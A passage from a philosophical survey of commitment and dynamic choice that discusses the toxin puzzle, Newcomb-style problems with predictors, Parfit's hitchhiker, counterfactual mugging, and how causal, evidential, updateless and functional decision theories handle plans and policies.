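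Levy objects to that rule. He accepts that intending and drinking is a better course of action than doing neither, but he thinks this doesn't make the drinking rational, because a rational course of action could contain an irrational act. If a course is rational because its outcome is better than the alternative's, then we should judge the act of drinking the same way, by comparing its outcome with the outcome of not drinking. Levy finds no explicit argument in Gauthier for judging the act by the course instead.

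Gauthier replies that we judge beliefs by whether they are true, which doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, so a useful way of reasoning can still lead to false beliefs. He thinks actions have no such independent standard. He concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by everything that follows from using them, including the sincere promises they make possible, and count an act as rational if the best way of deliberating selects it. But he admits that the opposing view is formally consistent. He mainly objects that it makes rationality self-defeating.

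Gauthier's own account has a milder form of the same problem. An apocalyptic threat might save someone from serious misfortune, but she couldn't sincerely make it because she would know that carrying it out would be irrational. Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can make an agent's life go best as judged from every point in time. Refusing to drink has the disadvantage of making some intentions unavailable, but given this concession, that doesn't prove refusing is irrational.

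### Leaving the question closed

Perhaps someone who has adopted a plan should carry it out without reconsidering it, and so doesn't need a reason that would survive reconsideration. The philosopher Richard Holton develops this idea in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He treats a resolution as an intention formed to hold out against desires one expects to have later, and weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily. A dieter who weighs up each slice of cake may decide every time that one more will do no harm. She does better if she remembers her resolution and doesn't weigh up the cake at all. This is rational, and because she doesn't reconsider, she never has to choose against her own current judgment.

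This account is closer to Spohn's early graph than Bratman's or Gauthier's is. Spohn also thinks that being decided includes intending not to reopen the question, and he draws no later node. Holton adds that reopening the question can be irrational. Levy cites Holton, Gauthier and McClennen when reporting how popular the case for drinking the toxin has become.

But unlike the toxin drinker, the dieter has a reason not to reconsider. She expects to judge badly if she reconsiders with the cake in front of her. In the toxin case, you expect to be sober and well informed tomorrow afternoon, and to notice correctly that drinking does you no good. People who never reconsider such plans do get the million, but they get it because of what the scanner detects at midnight. To use this as a reason for not reconsidering tomorrow, you would need Gauthier's claim that an act can be rational because it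 belongs to a profitable course of action.

You might still fail to think again, through habit or a lack of imagination, and a scanner could detect that. But you couldn't make this happen just by deciding tonight. If you believe that you ought to think again tomorrow and that you would then refuse, the third step of Kavka's argument applies again.

Hinchman (2015), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks why it should be rational to follow through on an intention that you would abandon if you deliberated again. He criticises both Holton and Bratman. In his view, when you commit yourself to something, you expect to be "swept along" later by a story you see yourself as part of. This account fits someone halfway through a marathon or a degree. It is harder to apply to a person who already has a million in the bank and must decide whether to drink a glass of poison, and Hinchman doesn't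 seem to want to apply it there. Levy quotes him as saying in 2003 that nobody can form the intention to drink without ignorance, manifest irrationality or outside measures.

### Being unable to and having reason not to

Verbeek distinguishes two ways a decision might keep Ulysses out of the bar. In *causal* commitment, he does something that removes the bar from his options, such as walking home by another street. In *rational* commitment, he can still go in, but his decision has made it irrational to do so.

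The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro has suggested that deciding is a causal commitment. Once Ulysses has really decided to go home, going to the bar is no longer possible for him, so going home is trivially the rational thing to do. Verbeek objects that deciding would then be enough to overcome weakness of will, since anyone who really decided to do the right thing would always do it. And if Ulysses spends the night drinking after all, we would blame him for not doing what he had decided, but Shapiro would have to say that he never really decided, which leaves us nothing to criticise.

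Spohn's early graph has a similar gap. The arrow from the decision to the drinking is causal, so it shows that someone who has decided to drink will drink. Verbeek asks why Ulysses *should* go home, and the arrow doesn't show why the drinker should drink.

Verbeek answers that Ulysses has reason to distrust his later judgment. When his friends call and he has no time to think, he may misjudge how much he values a quiet evening. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls disgusting and expects to change his mind in a few years. Mark shouldn't take a vow of chastity now, because he has no reason to think his older self will be mistaken.

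In the toxin puzzle, these grounds conflict with the rule Verbeek draws from them, that someone who has decided isn't free to reconsider unless she learns something new. You learn nothing new between midnight and the afternoon, because you knew all along that the money would arrive first and that the toxin would hurt. So if you had managed to form the intention to drink the toxin, the rule would require you to drink it. But the rule's purpose is to prevent last-minute mistakes, and you are in no danger of making one. If we go by that purpose, as I think Verbeek's treatment of Mark suggests we should, you may change your mind.

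### Can a decision create a reason?

Verbeek's theory requires decisions to affect what people have reason to do. He accepts that this is bootstrapping but argues that it is sometimes harmless. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter if it lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. It lands tails, so she now has a strong reason to give the treat to Jane. She wouldn't have had this reason if she had assigned heads to Jane instead.

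The philosopher John Broome replied that Jane should get the treat because Peter would have had it if the coin had landed heads. Verbeek answers that this is true only because of what the mother had decided. He seems right, but the example does little to help the toxin drinker. The mother already had a reason to be fair, and her decision settled which act would be fair. The toxin drinker has no existing reason that tonight's decision could turn into a reason to drink tomorrow, unless there is a reason to do what one has decided, and that is what we were trying to establish.

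Kavka says that a promise to yourself would give you a reason to carry out a plan if you were one of those strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, but that his agent isn't one of them. Levy argues that a promise you made purely for your own profit puts you under no moral obligation. At most it gives you a practical reason to look after your interests, and tomorrow you will do that better by not drinking the toxin.

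Two other accounts explain why decisions matter without letting them create new reasons, and neither favours drinking:

| | What a decision does | Applied to the toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Broome | Requires you either to carry it out or to give it up | You can give it up after the scan |
| Govert den Hartogh | Has the authority of a better-informed adviser, like a doctor's orders | You knew no more last night than you do now |

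Verbeek objects that Broome can't explain why plans resist reconsideration, since giving up a decision satisfies Broome's requirement just as well as carrying it out does. This is a fair criticism for ordinary plans, but in the toxin puzzle his account may give the right result, because a person who changes her mind after the scan isn't being inconsistent.

### Acts, intentions and plans in later work

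Some later work questions whether intentions deserve so much attention. Tenenbaum's *Minimalism about Intention* holds that actions should have the main role in the theory of practical rationality and intentions a far more modest one. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) also moves on from binding devices and resoluteness to complications about what actions and intentions are.

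These complications matter because the early graph treats deciding and drinking as two events with an arrow between them. If we treated them as stages of one action, not drinking would mean leaving that action unfinished, and we might no longer need the decision to supply a reason for a separate act. But people can rationally stop halfway through an action. Someone walking to a shop for milk should turn round if she remembers that she already has some. Similarly, you will already have the million when it is time to drink.

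Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, keeps Gauthier's aim but drops the emphasis on commitment. He argues that the cases Gauthier and McClennen rely on are versions of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box is already open. The farmer, for example, has already had his neighbour's help when he decides whether to return it. Greene proposes *inceptive maximization*, the rule that an agent should follow the plan that would have had the highest expected value at the beginning, even if another act has a higher expected value now.

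As Greene states it, this rule doesn't require the agent to have adopted the plan. It could therefore recommend one-boxing to the late-informed player, who would take both boxes under Gauthier's 1994 test, without relying on Spohn's claim that she had been committed all along. But if the plan's value at the beginning makes following it rational, then having adopted it gives an agent no further reason to follow it, and the early decision node would matter only for its effect on the predictor.

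## Does causal decision theory keep to its own plans?

An agent who follows causal decision theory wouldn't need a rule like Greene's if the plans she approved at the start always still looked best when the time came to act. Critics complain that she would pay for a binding device before a predictor makes his forecast, as if she didn't trust herself. They also complain that she makes a plan, learns nothing unexpected, and then abandons it. The two complaints sound alike, but causal theorists have a much better answer to the first.

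### What counts as keeping to a plan?

Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, call an agent dynamically consistent if, whenever she finds a plan acceptable at the start and follows it to some later point, she finds the rest of it acceptable there too. A plan specifies what the agent will do at each point she could reach by following it.

They don't require the reverse, that a plan she rejects at the start stay unacceptable. Suppose you can have a painting today, or wait and choose tomorrow between a piano and the same painting with a scratch on it. You can't say whether you prefer a painting or a piano. Waiting in order to take the scratched painting is plainly a bad plan today, but taking it tomorrow may be reasonable, because you still can't rank it against the piano.

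Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* distinguishes two senses in which a plan can be "acceptable" to an ideally rational agent whose basic desires stay the same and who gets no news about the world between her choices. The plan may have the highest causal expected utility given what she now believes, or it may be *choosable*, meaning that she could rationally settle on it if whole plans were her options. A plan can be acceptable in the first sense but not the second when settling on it changes her beliefs about a prediction. Suppose a predictor puts $10 in whichever of two boxes he expects her to leave behind. While she expects to take the left box, taking the right one has the higher expected utility. But once she settles on the right box, she has to conclude that the money is in the left one, so taking the right box was never choosable.

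For Schwarz, a choosable option must have the highest causal expected utility on the assumption that the agent chooses it. Such an option is an equilibrium, because choosing it gives her no reason to choose differently. If there are several equilibria, a causal theorist can permit all of them (the permissive theory) or only the one with the best expected result (the best-equilibrium theory). The two versions satisfy different principles of consistency:

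| Principle | Permissive theory | Best-equilibrium theory |
|---|---|---|
| If a plan has the highest expected utility at the start, so does each of its acts when its turn comes | Fails | Fails |
| If a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it stays choosable after the earlier acts | Holds | Fails |
| If a plan is choosable at the start, the agent can rationally carry it out one act at a time | Holds, given two assumptions | Fails |
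| If a plan has the highest expected utility assuming she will carry it out, so does each of its acts, on the same assumption, when its turn comes | Holds, given two assumptions | Holds, given two assumptions |

The two assumptions are, roughly, that the agent is always sure what she would do later if she acted differently now, and that if she is certain she will carry out a plan, she is certain she would complete it if she began it. The second principle in the table is the most popular in the literature, and Schwarz doesn't understand why. He sees no reason why an agent's opinion of a plan should stay the same while she carries it out, if carrying it out would be irrational. He cares more about the third principle.

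### Betting on the prediction

Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a defence of evidential decision theory, presents the Newcomb insurance problem. The agent first plays a small Newcomb game. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether he predicted her choice correctly. Betting that he was right wins her $25 or loses her $75, and betting that he was wrong wins her $75 or loses her $25. She knows about the bet from the start.

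Let *p* be her probability that he expected one box. Her four plans pay:

| Plan | He expected one box | He expected both | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that he was right | $125 | −$75 | 200*p* − 75 |
| One box, bet that he was wrong | $75 | $75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was right | $25 | $25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was wrong | $175 | −$25 | 200*p* − 25 |

Whatever the predictor forecast, taking both boxes and betting that he was wrong pays $50 more than taking one box and betting that he was right. Taking one box and betting that he was wrong likewise pays $50 more than taking both and betting that he was right. So an agent who uses causal decision theory to choose a whole plan will always plan to bet against the predictor.

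When the time comes to bet, she has already made her choice of boxes. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, her bets are worth:

He was right: 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $75 = $15

He was wrong: 0.1 × $75 − 0.9 × $25 = −$15

She therefore abandons her plan and bets that he was right, although her desires haven't changed and she has learned only what she herself did. An evidential theorist keeps to her plan. At the outset, taking one box and betting that the predictor was right is worth $105 to her, more than any other plan, and she still wants to make that bet later.

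A sophisticated agent foresees how she will bet and considers only the two plans that end that way. She takes one box if *p* is above one half and both boxes if it is below. Either way, another plan would have given her $50 more whatever the forecast. Neal explains that this was Ahmed's main point. Two-boxers criticise one-boxers for passing up $1,000 that they could have had whatever the predictor did, and the same kind of criticism now applies to causal theorists. Causal theorists can answer that the one-boxer passed up a better single act, whereas in the insurance problem getting the extra $50 takes two acts, and the agent chooses the better act each time. That answer assumes that we should judge acts one by one, which Gauthier, for example, denies.

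Neal finds a further difficulty that Ahmed doesn't discuss. The agent can't settle on either of the plans that causal theory favours. Suppose her probability *p* that the predictor expected one box starts at 0.8. Taking both boxes and betting against him is then worth $135 to her, so she leans towards that plan. But if she is going to take both boxes, he probably foresaw it. Her *p* falls to 0.1, and the plan is now worth −$5, while taking one box and betting against him is worth $75. If she switches to that plan, *p* rises to 0.9, and the plan she dropped is worth $155.

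### Could anyone play this game?

Neal argues from this instability that nobody could run the insurance problem by ordinary means. He imagines a display that shows how many boxes the agent will take, a button that changes the number, and a hidden timer that makes the choice final at a moment she can't foresee. She presses the button whenever the other plan looks better. Each press changes what she expects to do, and so what she thinks the predictor expected, and soon she presses again. The two plans are worth the same to her when 200*p* − 25 = 75, so *p* stays close to 0.5. She spends about half the time on each number, and her final choice is random as far as she can tell. It could depend on any stray thought about dinner or fidget in an uncomfortable chair, so even to be right 80% of the time, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail rather than sort people into categories.

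If he can do no better than chance, the conflict disappears, because betting that he was wrong is worth 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $25 = $25 when the time comes, and she makes the bet she planned.

It also disappears if he simulates her and, as in Neal's account of near-perfect prediction, she could equally well be the original or the simulation. If she expects her counterpart to take one box and bet that the predictor was right, her own plans are worth:

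One box, bet that he was right: $125

One box, bet that he was wrong: $100

Both boxes, bet that he was wrong: $50

Both boxes, bet that he was right: −$25

She does what she expects her counterpart to do, and she still wants to make the same bet at the second stage.

The impossibility argument applies best to people who try to use causal decision theory to choose a whole plan. A sophisticated agent settles on a choice at once, because leaning towards one box makes her more confident that the predictor expected one box, which makes taking one box look even better. Neal doubts that someone who noticed how much depended on her first impression would let it decide her choice. But a predictor could presumably learn which first impressions people tend to have, so it is less clear that the game would be impossible to run for sophisticated players.

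### When more control is worse

Schwarz avoids the instability by letting the agent toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. His predictor foresees perfectly whether she will take one box, take both or toss the coin, but not how the coin will land. She can now settle on one whole plan, which is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. This plan is worth $75 on average.

If she chooses one step at a time under the best-equilibrium theory, she does better. She knows she will bet that the predictor was right. Given that bet, taking one box is an equilibrium worth $125 and taking both is an equilibrium worth $25, so she takes one box. She would therefore not carry out the plan she would settle on in advance, and the third principle in the table fails.

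It seems odd that she does worse when she can settle both questions at once, since she does no worse for any given contents of the box. If the box holds $100, the coin plan averages $125, the same as taking one box and betting on the predictor. If it is empty, the coin plan averages $25 and the other plan loses $75. She does worse because the box is certain to be full only if she is going to take one box, and an agent who controls both choices can't rationally intend to do that. Schwarz concludes that an agent with the power to fix her later bet should not use that power.

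He uses another game to show how the rest of a plan can stop being choosable halfway through. The agent can press a first button and then a second. If the predictor expected her to press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If he expected anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and otherwise nothing. Pressing both is the only choosable plan. If she settled on pressing only the first, she would see that pressing neither pays $3 more. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer get the $15. Stopping there is now an equilibrium worth $12, so under the best-equilibrium theory she should stop rather than go on for $10.

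Both games show that causal decision theory can violate these principles. But they are poor evidence that violating them is a fault, because in each game the agent who departs from the plan ends up richer than one who keeps to it.

### Paying to stay out of a room

A causal theorist will also give up money to avoid a choice she expects to face. Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* begins with an envelope that contains $40 and two boxes, A and B, that contain $100 between them. The agent may take one of the three. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater put all $100 in B if he expected her to take A, all of it in A if he expected her to take B, and $50 in each box if he expected her to take the envelope. The causal values of the boxes always add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more to her. Causal theory therefore never recommends the envelope, even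 though whichever box she takes will probably be empty.

Now suppose that she first chooses between Room 1, where she simply gets $35, and Room 2, where she faces the Frustrater. She knows that in Room 2 she will take a box. In one of Spencer's examples, she thinks it 40% likely that A holds the $100, 40% likely that B does, and 20% likely that each holds $50. If only one box is full, she expects to pick it just 20% of the time. Room 2 is then worth:

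0.4 × (0.2 × $100) + 0.4 × (0.2 × $100) + 0.2 × $50 = $26

So she goes into Room 1, although Room 2 has an envelope containing $40. This violates what Spencer calls the Guaranteed Principle, which says that a rational agent always prefers a choice in which she knows that some particular option would give her a certain sum to a choice in which every option would give her a certain smaller sum. The argument for the principle is that extra options can't harm someone who will choose well among them. Spencer accepts that an agent who knows she will follow causal decision theory in Room 2 is sensible to avoid that room, but he thinks her mistake is following the theory there.

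Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that causal theorists can respond by either building risk aversion into their theory or rejecting the preference for playing safe as irrational. An agent who is risk-averse enough to take the envelope could enter Room 2 without worrying. An agent who rejects playing safe would still have to explain why she gives up $40 for $35.

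Spencer doesn't think an agent is irrational just because she ends up with less than she could have had. He describes a harsher insurance problem, with $10 in the transparent box and either $50 or a debt of $50 in the opaque one. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong guarantees a gain of $25, while taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was right guarantees a loss of $15. An agent who thinks both forecasts equally likely, and knows she will bet that the predictor was right, values one box at −$25 and both boxes at −$15, so she chooses the certain loss. Spencer compares her earlier and later selves to two players in a prisoner's dilemma. They want the same money, but the choice of boxes changes what the later self believes about the forecast. Each chooses correctly given her own beliefs, though together they lose $15, and Spencer finds nothing irrational in that.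 The comparison doesn't help with the two rooms, because if she thinks A and B equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value every plan that starts with Room 2 above Room 1.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz is less happy with such explanations. He discusses Dmitri Gallow's case of three boxes in a circle. The agent takes one and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next. A predictor has put nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the one after it and a bill for $100 in the one before it. If she is going to swap, her box probably contains the bill and the next one nothing. If she is going to keep her box, it probably contains nothing and the next one $100. Swapping is $40 better in both cases, even after the fee, so causal theory recommends it whichever box she took, and she can expect to lose $60. In advance she would never plan to swap, because she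 could take the box she would swap to and save the fee.

Gallow regards this as a tragedy of the commons between the agent's successive selves. Schwarz replies that no such tragedy can arise among people who all care only about the total, and attributes the result to a set-up that favours evidential theorists. But people who share a goal can still do badly together if they have different beliefs, as the two selves in the harsher insurance problem do.

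### Counting later acts as part of the plan

Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, thinks that the trouble with the two rooms comes from an awkward difference in how causal theorists usually value present and future acts. Inside Room 2, the agent values taking A by how likely she thinks it is that A holds the money. Outside the room, she treats taking A as something she expects to do, and so as a sign that A is empty. Rothfus proposes a causal theory that values present and future acts alike. If she thinks the two boxes equally likely to hold the $100, the comparison between whole plans is:

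Room 1: $35

Room 2, then box A: $50

Room 2, then box B: $50

Room 2, then the envelope: $40

She now prefers Room 2, as the Guaranteed Principle requires. Spencer had considered a comparison of this kind and rejected it, because he thinks an agent outside the rooms can only choose to enter Room 2, not to enter it and take a box.

Rothfus reports that valuing present and future acts alike doesn't make causal theorists satisfy the Guaranteed Principle in every case. It may also cost them money in this case. If the agent still takes a box once she is inside Room 2, she can expect $26 on the figures above, when Room 1 would have given her $35. She avoided Room 2 because she correctly predicted what she would do there, but under the new theory she ignores that prediction.

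Evidential theory also has problems. Huttegger and Rothfus report that it is dynamically inconsistent under one natural definition of plans, but consistent under a different definition. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a case with several choices in which evidential theorists predictably do worse than causal theorists.

### Two reasons to want a binding device

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend causal theory in cases where a series of sensible choices ends in disaster. In one of these, as Meacham retells it, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one after another. She enjoys each piece in proportion to its size, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10. No single piece makes the difference between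 taking finitely and infinitely many, so she should accept every one. She then gets the whole apple, worth 1, but is expelled, for a total of −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that being able to bind oneself is very useful, and that rational agents who can't do it are exploitable in some situations. They don't think Eve's pattern of choices is irrational if each choice is rational. They argue that a rule about whole sequences of choices would have no motivational force, because people face individual decisions at particular times.

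Meacham generalises their defence into the Binding Principle, which holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle, partly because it resembles an earlier one about randomised choices that he also finds faulty. He also shows that it would remove one of causal theory's defences. Causal theorists sometimes cite a series of ten baseball bets, with a predictor who announces before each bet whether the bettor will win it. Evidential theorists can expect to lose $7 over the series and causal theorists to gain $7. Evidential theorists who could bind themselves would avoid the loss, so under the principle it wouldn't count against their theory. But a causal theorist's poor result in a Newcomb problem would still count against hers if the predictor made his forecast before she was born, because binding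 can't help her there.

An agent may want a binding device to influence something else or to control herself. In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist wants the lawyer's contract only because it will influence the forecast. If she hasn't signed it and takes both boxes the next day, she still values a one-box forecast and the second box as much as she did before, but she can no longer influence the forecast. She is no more inconsistent than someone who would pay for a flu vaccination in October but not in December, when she already has flu.

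In the insurance problem, the forecast concerns only the boxes, so a device that fixed her bet would not affect the forecast. The device would still be worth $50 to her, because at every value of *p* her best plan is worth $50 more than the best plan she would carry out without it. Eve's case is similar, since nobody is predicting what she will do.

Huttegger and Rothfus give willingness to pay for a commitment as a typical result of dynamic inconsistency, but it is evidence of inconsistency only if the agent would still pay when nobody could detect the commitment. A secret contract to take one box would cost the Newcomb player $1,000, but a secret contract to bet that the predictor was wrong would look as good to the insurance player as a public one. The answer about lost opportunities therefore works for Newcomb's problem but not for the insurance player or Eve. For them, the causal theorist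 has to argue, as Arntzenius and colleagues do, that departing from a plan is not a fault if each choice is rational.

### Moving the decision before the forecast

In Newcomb's problem, an early decision influences the forecast, as the contract did, but causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes if the agent chooses again once the boxes are in front of it.

In the insurance problem, moving the decision has a different effect. Suppose a single early decision settles both the boxes and the bet, and the predictor forecasts her choice of boxes from it with 90% accuracy. The possible decisions are worth:

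One box, bet that he was right: 0.9 × $125 − 0.1 × $75 = $105

One box, bet that he was wrong: $75

Both boxes, bet that he was right: $25

Both boxes, bet that he was wrong: 0.1 × $175 − 0.9 × $25 = −$5

She decides to take one box and bet that he was right, and she doesn't need willpower to keep to this plan. If she reconsiders only the boxes after the forecast, she is 90% sure that he expected one box. Given how she will bet, taking one box is worth $105 and taking both is worth $25. If she reconsiders only the bet, betting that he was right is still worth $15. She would abandon the plan only if she reconsidered both choices together, because taking both boxes and betting against him would then look worth $155.

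Suppose that in the two-room case she decides before the Frustrater makes his prediction, and that he is right 80% of the time. Deciding to enter Room 2 and take the envelope is worth $40, while deciding to take one of the boxes is worth at most $20. So she decides on Room 2 and the envelope, which satisfies the Guaranteed Principle. But once she is in the room, she should think that he probably predicted this and put $50 in each box. If she chooses again there, causal theory recommends taking a box, for an expected gain of $10 over the envelope. If he could foresee that she would choose again, her early decision wouldn't have led him to put $50 in each box.

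Eve's problem contains no forecast for an early decision to influence. A single decision to stop after a hundred pieces could help her only if it left her no later decision about the next piece. The Newcomb player and the agent in Room 2 must likewise have no later decision, but they also need to influence the predictor. Placing the decision node before the forecast gives them that influence, but they have no later choice because Spohn separately requires each act to have only one decision.

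## Should a plan bind after the agent has seen what was predicted?

The agents discussed so far mostly act without knowing what the predictor forecast. If an agent could see the forecast before acting, deciding early on a single act would no longer be enough, because she might want to act differently after a favourable forecast than after an unfavourable one. She would need a policy, a plan that assigns an act to each thing she might observe. Following it might then mean doing something that she can see will leave her worse off.

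### A policy as the early node

In Spohn's early graph, only the decision leads directly into the act. If the early node is a policy, what the agent observes leads into the act as well:

Early policy: policy → forecast → observation → act; policy → act

Spohn would put a second decision node after the observation, where the agent can decide again and drop the plan. With a policy node, she only carries out the action the policy assigns to what she has seen.

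The value of a policy before she has observed anything is

the sum, over everything she might observe, of (the probability that she observes it if she has this policy) × (the value of what she then gets if she has this policy).

Once she has made an observation, causal and evidential theorists update on it. They discard the possibilities it rules out and compare the acts that remain open. In simplified form, MacDermott and colleagues write the two causal quantities as follows, where "do" marks an intervention:

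Before observing: E(*U* | do(*policy* = *π*))

After observing *x*: E(*U* | do(*act* = *a*), *observation* = *x*)

The first formula intervenes on the policy and leaves out the observation. Both changes are necessary. An agent who compared policies but still took her observation as given would normally make the same choice as if she had compared acts.

### Two transparent boxes

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if he expects the agent to take one box *on seeing that it is full*. He is right 99% of the time. Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, names the four possible policies:

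| Policy | If the million is there | If it is not | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Conformist | One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| Two-boxer | Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Rebel | Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

The conformist does best, with an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000. The predictor forecasts how the agent would react to a full box, rather than how many boxes the agent will take, because of the rebel. If he forecast the number and filled the box accordingly, a rebel would prove him wrong every time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the graph would then contain a loop, since the forecast would depend on the act and the act on the forecast. There is no loop if the forecast depends on the policy instead.

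Now suppose she looks and sees the million. Taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000, so causal theory recommends taking both. Evidential theory does too, because she knows what the box contains and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. The predictor can foresee this, so followers of either theory will nearly always find the box empty.

An evidential theorist would therefore pay for a blindfold, and *Functional Decision Theory* counts this against her theory. If the predictor took the blindfold into account, she would be playing the ordinary game again and could expect $990,000 instead of $11,000. A blindfolded causal theorist would still take both boxes, but a binding device could help her. In Drescher's example, the agent puts $1,001 in escrow before the forecast and gets it back only if she takes one box, so taking both would leave her $1 worse off than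 taking one.

Causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether one-boxing is a loss in the ordinary game, but they agree that an agent who keeps to the conformist policy in the transparent game knowingly gives up $1,000.

### A ride out of the desert

Derek Parfit described a case in which keeping to the policy seems more natural. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they get there. He can't make her pay, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. She values her life at $1,000,000.

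Pay on reaching town: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990

Don't pay: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

In town, paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing, so causal and evidential theorists won't pay. If they can foresee this in the desert, they can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the hitchhiker's case as the transparent Newcomb game in another form, with the rescue in place of the million and the fare in place of the $1,000. They ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, and suggest that the framing or the moral overtones may be responsible. I think the moral overtones matter, because someone who has made a promise to the person who saved her life has reasons to pay him that don't apply to leaving money in a box. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that you can get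 agents who resist blackmail or cooperate with their copies by giving them pride or concern for others and letting them follow causal decision theory. A grateful hitchhiker would likewise pay because she wanted to. To test whether a policy should bind her, the case must assume that she cares only about money and survival.

The hitchhiker also decides before the driver predicts what she will do, since he asks her in the desert. His lie detection works like the toxin scan, and Spohn's early node fits both cases. She should also pay under Gauthier's 1994 test, because she ends up alive and $1,000 poorer, which is better than if she had never committed.

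### Paying after the coin has landed

In the next case, the agent has gained nothing from the policy by the time she has to act. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a trustworthy being called Omega that predicts people's choices. Omega has tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if she would have paid $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks her for the $100. She has never heard of the game before and will never meet Omega again.

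Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse: $0

With advance notice, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. As things are, paying makes you $100 poorer and has no other effect.

In the transparent game, the agent's policy affects what she is likely to see. In Nesov's game it can't affect the coin, only what she would have received on heads. The hitchhiker gives back a small part of what her policy gained her, whereas the player in Nesov's game would be paying for a prize she can no longer win. Gauthier's test treats these cases differently. Even if the player had committed herself before the toss, keeping the commitment would leave her $100 worse off than never having made it, so the test would let her refuse unless the commitment was part of a general practice that had left her better off.

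Putting the policy node before the toss doesn't settle what the agent should do. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a causal theory in which the agent intervenes on her policy, and notices that it allows two calculations. The agent can hold the coin fixed at tails, the result she knows, which makes paying worth −$100. Or she can treat the coin as though it might still land either way, which makes paying worth $4,950. Barnett chooses the second calculation but finds no compelling argument for it in this case, and supports it with the case of the hitchhiker, who can give the driver a credible assurance only if she won't update on having reached town. That support is limited, because the hitchhiker was rescued as a result of her assurance, while an assurance would have gained the agent nothing in the coin case.

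Someone who declines to update also has to choose which earlier probabilities to use. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines an opposite being who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. Let *p* be the chance of meeting this being instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about a third. If you rule out the opposite being because you have already met Omega, you need a reason for not also using the observation that the coin landed tails. Another commenter asks why anyone should use old probabilities when she has newer ones.

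Defenders can reply that the two observations differ because Omega's prize depended on what you would do on tails, which connects the two sides of the coin, while nothing in his offer depends on the opposite being. In answer to a similar worry about fraud, Barnett argues that someone who secretly tossed the coin until it landed tails would be offering a different game, in which a policy of paying always loses, and that the theory would recommend refusing.

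### Acting as if you had committed yourself

Two theories recommend paying Omega even though you made no decision before his toss. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of this debate. An agent who follows the theory finds the policy that looks best before any observation, then takes the action that policy assigns to what she has seen. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* justifies paying on the grounds that your decision can influence both the heads branch and the tails branch.

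Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, reaches similar verdicts by treating a choice as the output of a mathematical function. A good predictor computes the same function, much as two calculators give the same answer to a sum without influencing each other. When the agent sees two full boxes, she compares what would follow if her function output "one box" for that input with what would follow if it output "both". If it output "both", the predictor would probably have worked that out and not put the million in its box. So she takes only the box with the million, even though she can see that both are full.

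Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general method for working out what else would be different if a function had a different output. Barnett thinks the difficulty is serious, because a function can't have a different output for the same input, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. A graph with a policy node avoids this, since a person could have had a different policy.

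MacDermott and colleagues show how much of the result depends on the node and how much on the mathematics. In their "mechanised" graphs, every variable has a second variable behind it, which fixes how it responds to its causes. For an act, this second variable is the decision rule, which determines what the agent does after each observation. An arrow runs from the decision rule to whatever governs the predictor's forecast. Intervening on the decision rule therefore changes both the act and the forecast. The main theories then give these verdicts:

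| | Ordinary Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless causal theorist intervenes on her decision rule and ignores what she has seen, but counts only ordinary physical effects. This is enough to make her one-box in both games. Functional theory differs from her theory only in the last column, where the player and her copy run the same code but neither influences the other.

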